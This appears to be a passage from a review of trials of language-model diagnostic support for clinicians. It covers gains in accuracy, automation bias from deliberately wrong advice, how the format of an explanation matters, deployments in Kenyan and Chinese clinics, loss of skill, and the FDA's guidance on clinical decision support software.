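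Everyone in this trial had first taken a course on using language models. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, describes at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output, while LUMS says the course lasted 20 hours.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
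|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| McDuff and colleagues, lists of up to ten | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | 28% | 49% | 67% on a wider set of records |

The first three rows show scores for written reasoning (medians for Goh and colleagues, averages for the others) and the last two show diagnostic accuracy, so the gaps between columns are more informative than the scores.

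Training may explain the contrast between the trials in Pakistan and the United States, but the trials also differed in country, model and time allowed. Qazi and colleagues conclude that their result underscores the need for AI education. However, both of their groups took the course, so the trial measures only what access to GPT-4o adds for trained physicians. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign the course at random and give everyone the model.

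How well the control group performed probably explains part of the difference. Qazi and colleagues' control group scored about 40 points below the model, which left far more room for improvement than the 18-point gap in Goh and colleagues' trial. Rare diseases also leave a lot of room for improvement, because few physicians have seen them and a model can suggest diagnoses they would not have considered. In Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 such cases, then diagnosed them again on the same day after seeing a general-purpose model's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% for mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% for senior ones. The study had no control group, so these gains are not directly comparable with RaDaR's, but they suggest that a model may not need special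 training on rare diseases to help physicians diagnose them.

The way the case reached the model may explain why Everett and colleagues found a larger gain than Goh and colleagues. Room for improvement cannot explain the difference, since the cases were the same and the control scores almost identical. Goh and colleagues' physicians could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked, so a physician who typed in only part of a case would have received advice based on only that part. Everett and colleagues had clinicians paste in the full text after a live demonstration, and AMIE's interface contained the full text from the start.

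Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement. But their clinicians were also more used to the technology, with 39% using generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. Chance may also have contributed, because the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap.

Showing the model the clinician's own diagnoses can also make its second opinion less useful. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician had entered them first, but in only 3% where the model had given its analysis first. This happened even though the prompt told the model to disregard the clinician's answers. A doctor who mentions "probable reflux" when asking for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back and take the agreement as independent confirmation.

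The task matters as well. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, of 92 physicians, in which GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about managing patients by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. A checklist of options may help physicians more in choosing a treatment than in choosing a diagnosis.

### From written cases to patients

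Like most benchmarks, all of these trials used prepared written cases, so the physicians did not have to question or examine anyone. They were also volunteers with no other patients waiting. The RaDaR group took about four minutes per case, and Goh and colleagues' physicians took around nine, which would be hard to spare for every patient in a busy emergency department. Under time pressure, doctors might use the model less or check its answers less carefully.

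The RaDaR trial is also limited because every patient in it had a rare disease. In an ordinary clinic, most patients with puzzling symptoms have a common disease. RaDaR might suggest rare diseases to doctors who would otherwise have made the right diagnosis, and its confident tone could lead to unnecessary genetic tests and worry. The trial could not measure how often this would happen.

The trials also depended on whatever errors the models happened to make, so most of them provide little evidence about how physicians respond to a particular piece of bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studies this directly by giving physicians deliberately wrong recommendations.

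None of the trials followed patients. A correct diagnosis improves a patient's health only if it changes a test, referral or treatment early enough to matter. Chen and colleagues say that a trial of RaDaR in routine care could take years, because patients with rare diseases are scarce and take so long to diagnose. A trial in common emergencies would be faster. A hospital could randomly assign shifts to work with or without a model, then count how many patients it sent home with an undiagnosed heart attack.

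## Experiments with wrong advice and with different explanations

Physicians often follow a model's advice when it is wrong, even if they have been trained to check it. To measure the effect, some researchers have planted errors in a model's advice, withheld the advice from some physicians, or changed the accompanying explanation. These experiments show that wrong advice does harm, but they provide much weaker evidence that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians catch the errors.

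### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of the output. Each vignette came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, which the physicians could consult or ignore. A random half of the physicians saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

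The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), called for subtle, clinically significant errors that a trained doctor could still identify. For the woman with chest pain, such an error might be saying that one normal ECG rules out a heart attack. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
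|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the vignettes that contained them, the adjusted loss on those vignettes was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for the leading diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among physicians who read a flawed recommendation may have been even larger.

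Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so untrained physicians' scores might have fallen even more. No group worked without a model, so the trial cannot show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none. In the same team's earlier trial, physicians with similar training averaged about 43% without a model. If the vignettes and marking were comparable, even advice that was wrong half the time was better than none, but the cases may have differed.

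A deployed model would normally be wrong less often than this one, so it would do less total harm. But highly accurate automation also strengthens automation bias, which could make each error harder to catch.

### Agreeing with a wrong suggestion by chance

A physician who agrees with a model's wrong suggestion may have reached the same diagnosis without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens.

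Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. GPT-4o played the patients, using vignettes from a set of 40 difficult cases. A diagnostic assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses with brief reasons, and a computer decided at random whether the physician would see them. The assistant produced suggestions even when they were hidden, so the researchers could also compare physicians' diagnoses with advice the physicians had not seen.

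The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time when the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden. The difference of 17.0 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = 0.09), and the results are compatible with anything from no automation bias to a large amount of it.

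More than two thirds of the 55.8% agreement would probably have occurred even if the physicians had not seen the assistant's suggestions. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, the figure would have looked like widespread overreliance. One reason for the overlap is that the assistant and the physician worked from the same conversation. If the physician never asks the woman whether she has been sweating, both lack that information and may settle on reflux.

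Showing physicians the suggestions did more good than harm overall. In every 100 consultations, physicians agreed with a correct suggestion about 52 times when they could see it and 39 times when they could not. They agreed with a wrong suggestion about 21 times when they could see it, compared with 16 when they could not. Physicians could list up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which they included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, the unassisted physicians could not look anything up, which probably enlarged the gain. The paper also lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

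The benefit also depended on how hard the case was. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. Chance probably exaggerates this contrast, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unassisted physicians in the same study got wrong. If those physicians missed a case through bad luck, it would count as hard, and the assistant would seem to help more than it did. Some harm on easy cases is still plausible, because a physician who already has the right answer can only make it worse by changing it.

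### Earlier evidence from mammograms

Radiologists had documented automation bias before most physicians had access to a language model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

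| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so their results do not show how well the radiologists would have read the same images without suggestions.

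AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these images when using the tool, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 unaided.

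The tool's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On the 14 cases where the tool wrongly marked something suspicious, the readers recognised a healthy breast more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). They could inspect a wrong mark and reject it, but had nothing to inspect when a mark was missing.

A diagnostic trace has the same weakness. If a trace attributes the woman's pain to reflux and gives reasons for ruling out a clot in the lung, her doctor can check both claims, but if it never mentions a heart attack, the doctor has to think of that possibility unprompted. Both mammography studies were small, and a mark on an image is much simpler than a paragraph of argument. Still, the Nottingham study suggests that omissions deserve at least as much attention as false statements.

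### A bare answer, a ranked list and a chain of thought

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) measured how different explanations affect physicians. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States each typed diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, based on a short description and one or two scans per case. They were randomly assigned to work without a model or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

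The "standard" output gave one diagnosis with either no explanation or a brief one that mostly repeated the case. The second format was a differential diagnosis that ranked five diseases, each with a short justification. The third was a chain of thought that led step by step to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Average length | Radiologists' gain over no support (95% confidence interval) |
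|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 63 words | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first disease, 80% for the whole list | 209 words | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 189 words | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The radiologists who saw a chain of thought also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw an answer with no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw a ranked list (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

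More accurate advice could explain part of the gain, whether or not anyone read the reasoning. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote a chain of thought and in 15 when it gave a bare answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so one extra correct answer could raise their average by up to 4.5 points, which is more than half of the chain of thought's advantage over the bare answer.

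To remove this effect, the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct, or equally incorrect, in all three formats. On those cases, radiologists scored 77.6% without support, 89.6% with the bare answer, 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the ranked list. The chain of thought had no significant effect in this analysis. The researchers note that the restriction also removes the cases where support made the biggest difference.

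The restricted analysis also provides little evidence about wrong advice. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the scores are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all or nearly all of them. The results therefore suggest only that the format matters little when the model is right.

### The adjusted analyses

Several other analyses support the researchers' conclusion. The most relevant one uses all the cases and adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with a chain of thought as with a bare answer (P = 0.016), and about 2.8 times as high as with a ranked list. This is the best evidence in the study that the format itself helped, but the analysis doesn't adjust for how hard each case was. GPT-4 gave five wrong bare answers and four wrong chains of thought, so one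 unusually easy or hard case could shift the result.

Adjusting for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics raised the advantage over no support to 15.1 points. The advantage over the bare answer became less certain, at 7.0 points (P = 0.081), but the paper also reports the same figures for a comparison with the control group, so one of the two descriptions is probably a mistake.

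When the researchers adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the chain of thought was 4.6 points better than no support and only 2.5 points better than the bare answer. This adjustment may be too strict, because the length of GPT-4's output depends almost entirely on its format. A chain of thought has to be longer than a bare answer to include the reasoning.

The chain of thought did better in each of these analyses, so its advantage over working alone is fairly secure. Comparing it with an answer given without reasoning isolates the value of the written reasoning, but its advantage in that comparison is less secure.

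### Rejecting wrong diagnoses

Adherence is the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. It is more direct evidence of whether reasoning helps physicians catch errors. In the table, adherence to the ranked list means matching its first disease.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Bare answer | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
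| Diagnosis wrong, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis correct, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis correct, explanation correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

Radiologists who read a chain of thought accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. The claim that reasoning helps physicians reject errors therefore holds only in comparison with the ranked list. The chain-of-thought group had 92 answers and the bare-answer group had 120, too few to rule out a benefit or harm of ten percentage points.

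All four chains of thought that led to a wrong diagnosis also contained errors in the explanation, which a careful reader could have found. Yet the radiologists do not seem to have treated such errors as a warning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, they accepted it 94.0% of the time if the chain of thought contained an error and 90.8% of the time if it did not. They may have judged the diagnosis by looking at the scan themselves and paid less attention to the explanation. That would be good practice in radiology, but clinicians seldom have such a direct check in open-ended diagnosis.

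The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that physicians are trained to think in differential diagnoses. GPT-4's first disease was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right disease was second on the list. Radiologists still chose the first one most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases seems complete, which discourages readers from thinking of others. That could explain why radiologists missed diseases that were absent from the list, but not why they passed over the correct one in second place. They may have favored the first disease because it was ranked first.

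The comparison doesn't show how often radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided, which hidden suggestions like those of Cusacovich and colleagues would have helped measure. The three formats were wrong on different sets of cases, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. If the first disease on the list was usually a close mimic of the right one, many radiologists might have chosen it without help. Because the data are public, other researchers could check how often the control group made the same mistakes.

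Matching rates also don't show what radiologists diagnosed after rejecting GPT-4's wrong answer. Some will have found the right disease, which is better for the patient, and others will have chosen another wrong one.

### Explanations that revealed a biased model

In an earlier experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations that should have made a model's faults obvious. They gave 457 hospital clinicians vignettes with chest X-rays and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary image model for three vignettes and from a systematically biased model for another three. A random half of the clinicians also saw an explanation based on the X-ray image.

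The explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The table shows how clinicians' accuracy changed from their unaided baseline of 73.0%.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
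| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, but this was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even when an explanation faithfully shows what the model used, and no clinician would accept that as a medical reason, it can fail to help the clinician reject the answer.

Written reasoning could reveal a model's fault more clearly than a highlighted X-ray. Readers have to interpret a highlighted area of bone, while a sentence such as "the patient is old, so pneumonia is likely" states the bad reason openly. But a language model might leave that sentence out. If its written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached the diagnosis, it will contain only acceptable medical reasons, and the fault would be harder to see than it was in the X-ray experiment.

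There is little evidence on written reasoning and biased output. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that general models' lists of diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it. Similarly, participants in the radiology study followed wrong advice about as often with a chain of thought as without one.

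### A traffic light from other models

If reading the reasoning does not reliably expose errors, a separate warning might. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

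A random half also received a two-part "nudge". The first part stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to set realistic expectations. The second part rated each recommendation with a number and a coloured traffic light, to show physicians where to look more closely. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). If all the gain came from the three vignettes with errors, it was about 15 points on each. That is roughly half of what physicians lost to planted errors in the team's earlier trial, although that trial used a different model and different physicians.

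The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it does not show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have worked, because a physician cannot use a general statement about accuracy to decide which of six recommendations to doubt.

Planted errors probably make the traffic light look more effective than it would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors into one model's advice, so the other three models were unlikely to make the same ones. With natural errors, several models may make the same mistake because they were trained on similar text or because the patient's record is misleading. If the nurse's "reflux?" misled all four models, the light could be green for the wrong diagnosis and make the doctor more confident in it. A trial using the models' natural errors would measure how often this happens.

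### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

Another possible safeguard is to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Physicians who see the model's diagnosis first may anchor on it, and Everett and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists did this with AI findings. But a doctor who has already chosen a diagnosis may dismiss a better one. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which family doctors benefited most from suggestions they received before forming their first hypotheses.

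Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in their trial of a specially prompted GPT-4. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and cases, clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 3.0 points higher than those who answered first and revised after seeing it. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

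Seeing the model first had a clearer advantage for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would most directly affect a patient. Clinicians in that group scored 8.9 points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also spent less time per case (631 seconds compared with 688), but that difference was not significant in the main analysis.

The result does not show that model-first is safer. GPT-4 alone scored well above the unaided clinicians, so anything that brought clinicians closer to its answers would tend to raise their scores. The same influence could lower their scores with a model that was wrong more often, or on the minority of cases where GPT-4 was wrong. The researchers planted no errors and did not separate the scores by whether the model was right.

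Technical problems also weakened the doctor-first version. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model failed to display its comparison of the two opinions in 10% of those cases. The model also tended to repeat the clinician's recommended next steps, as it did the diagnoses. Its recommendations included all of the clinician's own in 52% of doctor-first cases, compared with 24% when the model answered first. Neither version in the trial kept both opinions independent. A doctor-first system would do so if the doctor recorded a diagnosis that the model never saw.

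### What carries over to models trained on diagnostic reasoning

None of these experiments used a language model fine-tuned on diagnostic reasoning. Cusacovich and colleagues and Everett and colleagues state that they did no fine-tuning. The Cusacovich system retrieved clinical guidelines instead. Qazi and colleagues used versions of ChatGPT, and Spitzer and colleagues changed only the prompt. The mammography and X-ray studies did not test language models.

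Wrong advice from fine-tuned models probably lowers clinicians' accuracy too. Experiments have found this effect with a language model, a commercial image tool, a biased image model and suggestions that were only said to come from AI, so it does not seem to depend on how the advice was produced. The RaDaR trial also suggests this, since physicians who used that fine-tuned model were highly confident in about two thirds of their wrong diagnoses.

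The size of the effect is harder to predict. Clinicians' ratings of the psychiatric model ClinMPO showed that training can make explanations clearer even when the answer becomes wrong. A clearer explanation of a wrong diagnosis could persuade more physicians. However, errors in GPT-4's explanations hardly affected whether radiologists accepted its diagnoses. If physicians pay that little attention to explanations, making them clearer may matter less than critics fear or developers hope.

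The results on explanation format may apply least to models trained on expert reasoning. GPT-4's chains of thought averaged 189 words and led to one diagnosis, whereas these models often discuss several diseases before choosing one. Their traces therefore combine features of the chain of thought and the ranked list, and the radiology study does not show which would have the stronger influence. The study also used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and newer models make different and probably fewer mistakes.

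A direct test would give physicians the same cases and the same suggested diagnoses, some of them wrong, and vary only the explanation. One group would see only the diagnosis, another would also see a trace from a general model, and a third would instead see a trace from the same model after training on expert reasoning. A fourth group would see no advice, to show how many physicians would make each mistake unaided. The trial would need about 290 answers to cases with wrong advice in each group to detect a fall in adherence from 30% to 20%, and more to allow for several answers from each physician. Even 290 is about three times as many as the chain-of-thought group provided in the radiology study.

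## Use in clinics and the rules on clinician review

Language models already advise clinicians about real patients, and researchers have completed large randomised trials of two such systems. Both are general-purpose models that their developers adapted with prompts. The trials show how clinicians respond to a model's advice during ordinary work, but they provide only indirect evidence about models fine-tuned on diagnostic reasoning. RaDaR and RareSeek-R1 are fine-tuned in this way, but their published tests used past records and prepared cases.

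| System | Underlying model | Fine-tuned on clinical reasoning? | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | GPT-4o | No | Patients at Kenyan primary care clinics |
| PreA | GPT-4.0 mini | No (a version tuned on local consultations did worse) | Patients at two Chinese hospitals |
| Prof. Valmed | A language model that answers from retrieved documents | None reported | Written cases only |

### AI Consult in Nairobi

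Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool checks the record in the background as the officer fills it in. The tool returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge. Each result comes with a short explanation, and officers write down their own diagnosis before the tool gives feedback on it.

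*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers. Physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24), which implies errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for officers without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

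The raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, which can make the same diagnosis look better supported, so part of the gain may be in documentation. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

At first, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the comparison group, where the software ran without displaying anything. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. In the first month, before most of this work, diagnostic errors fell by only 6%, which could have been due to chance.

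The raters still found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the tool's last result for the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% where it was red.

A team that included three of the same Penda researchers then ran a randomised trial at the clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the tool may have had a modest benefit or none. It again improved the notes, and experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate when the officer had the tool.

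The trial began four days after the earlier study ended. Some officers in the control group may therefore have learned from using the tool before, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Treatment failure was also rarer than expected, so the trial could not measure a small effect precisely.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% (42 alerts) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Because so few alerts contained bad advice, most of these officers must have failed to act fully on reasonable advice.

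This is the opposite of automation bias, which a review of red alerts is unlikely to detect. A red alert contradicts what the officer has written, so the 1,000 cases would not include an officer who makes a wrong diagnosis, sees a green tick and looks no further.

### PreA and the search for copied diagnoses

PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It writes a report with the history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses, each with evidence for and against. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with a helper, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

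Patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, and specialists read its report for an average of 15 seconds. Consultations took 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists rated PreA's reports much more helpful than the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were simply adopting PreA's assessments. They trained a classifier on 876 clinical notes to distinguish patients who had used PreA from those who had not. Its F1 score was 0.57, about what coin tosses would score with groups of these sizes. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes also did not differ significantly between the groups. They call this "compelling evidence" that physicians did not adopt the model's content directly.

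Similarity between the two sets of notes is limited evidence that specialists still formed their own opinions. The researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from copying it into the notes, but a specialist could still have accepted PreA's diagnosis and typed it. If PreA mostly suggested the diagnoses that specialists usually make, the notes would look alike even if some specialists had stopped forming their own opinions.

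Other results from the trial suggest that the specialists did use PreA's diagnoses. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's note in 66.7% of cases, and in most of the others the specialist had recorded no diagnosis to compare. When both recorded a diagnosis, they agreed more than 90% of the time. PreA may have been right that often, or specialists may have followed it. The published analysis does not separate these explanations, but cases where PreA was wrong would help to do so.

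Before the trial, the team also fine-tuned a version of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from rural clinics and community health centres, then compared it with the original on 300 simulated patients. Raters who did not know which version they were judging scored the original's diagnoses at 4.67 out of 5 and the fine-tuned version's at 2.47. The fine-tuned version failed to give a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases. It had learned patterns from very short consultations, including their omissions and unfriendly tone.

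This result illustrates a risk of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its examples, whatever their quality. It is not evidence against training on good reasoning traces, because recordings of hurried consultations are very different from an expert's written reasoning.

### Certified software that saved time

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (September 2026) described a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model product that has carried the European Union's CE mark for medical use since March 2025. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues reported the trial, called ALLIANCE, in a medRxiv preprint, which Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) also summarises. Eighty-two physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatological cases taken from published reports, and no patients took part.

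The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 22.2% of cases before they consulted Prof. Valmed and 33.3% afterward. Among physicians who used their usual resources instead, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 35.0%. Those using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. Prof. Valmed alone was also right in 33.3% of cases, so the physicians who used it did not improve on its accuracy on average.

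Physicians who used the software reported average confidence of 57%, far above their accuracy. The control group was also overconfident, and Yesil Science reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups, so the software may not have caused the overconfidence. The study used only three cases, all rare diseases, and a different selection might have produced quite different accuracy figures. The time saving is a more reliable finding, and it would be valuable in a busy clinic if accuracy did not fall there.

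A certified product's answers can still be hard for a clinician to check. In *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026) tested Prof. Valmed, which is certified, on 60 written cases. Its first diagnosis was right in 23.3% of them, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking, which has no such certification. Prof. Valmed bases its answers on documents it retrieves and cites, but the researchers found that its citations often seemed unrelated to the case. Many came from drug information sheets, which would do little to help a physician verify the diagnosis.

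### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use a model every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor moves the camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, before and after it became routine. According to Sánchez, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

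That is six fewer patients in every hundred. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes, such as different patients or a heavier workload, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing. The software also helps while it is in use, raising detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues that Sánchez reviews. A loss of skill would matter most when the software was unavailable or missed something.

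The result is a reason to check for the same problem with language models, but it is a poor guide to how large the problem would be, because the tasks differ. Finding a polyp is a visual search, and a doctor who expects the software to mark polyps may scan the screen less actively. Diagnosis from a history depends on remembering diseases and weighing findings against each other. Clinicians could get out of practice at that too, especially if a model gives them a differential diagnosis before they have thought of one.

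Early evidence from Penda points the other way. The share of visits in which AI Consult's *first* verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study among officers who could see the alerts, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers learned from the tool to avoid common mistakes. This is plausible because the tool comments on what an officer has already written and gives a reason, as a supervisor would.

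However, the study lasted less than three months, the officers still had the tool, and the measure was the tool's own rating. The officers may have learned, in part, which entries avoid an alert. The software can already run without displaying anything, so Penda could test whether the skill lasts by hiding the alerts from some experienced users and having physicians rate their visits.

### The American rule on reviewing the "basis"

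In the United States, diagnostic software may fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) oversight of devices, if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a health professional's decision with recommendations. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a diagnosis or treatment decision.

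The FDA issued its current guidance on clinical decision support software on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the guidance as final, though it is not legally binding. One example in the guidance, which a consultancy transcribes in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is close to a diagnostic language model. The software produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review and finalise. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on this software, even if it gives only one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable.

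Small differences can change a product's status. A model that reads the words "normal ECG" in a report is using medical information, while one that interprets the tracing is analysing a signal and remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA thinks a professional may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation independently when a decision is time-critical. The guidance does not define "time-critical", but a model that advises on the woman with chest pain would probably qualify. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

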